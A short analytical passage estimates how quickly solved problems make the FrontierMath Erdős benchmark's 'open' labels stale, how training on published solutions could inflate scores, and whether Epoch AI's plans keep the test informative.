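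If 1% of the remaining open problems were solved each month, 11% of the "open" labels would be out of date after a year. At 10% a month, 72% would be. A new model trained on all the published solutions and able to reproduce half of them would then score about 6% at the slower rate and 36% at the faster one, without solving anything new. The faster rate is unlikely to last a whole year, since easier problems tend to be solved first and a single release supplied many of the October solutions. But three months at that rate would still put 27% of the labels out of date.

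Leaving out the solved problems, as Epoch AI plans to do, prevents the inflated scores but shrinks the test. If 10% of the remaining problems were solved each month, only about 19 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős would be left after a year, and each would be worth more than five percentage points.

Epoch AI also argues that failures will remain informative, because if a later model cannot solve a problem that an earlier one solved, it is presumably weaker. That is reasonable for problems that the earlier model solved every time. But GPT-6 Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture in only one of three attempts, so a single failure by its successor on that problem would be little evidence that the successor is weaker.
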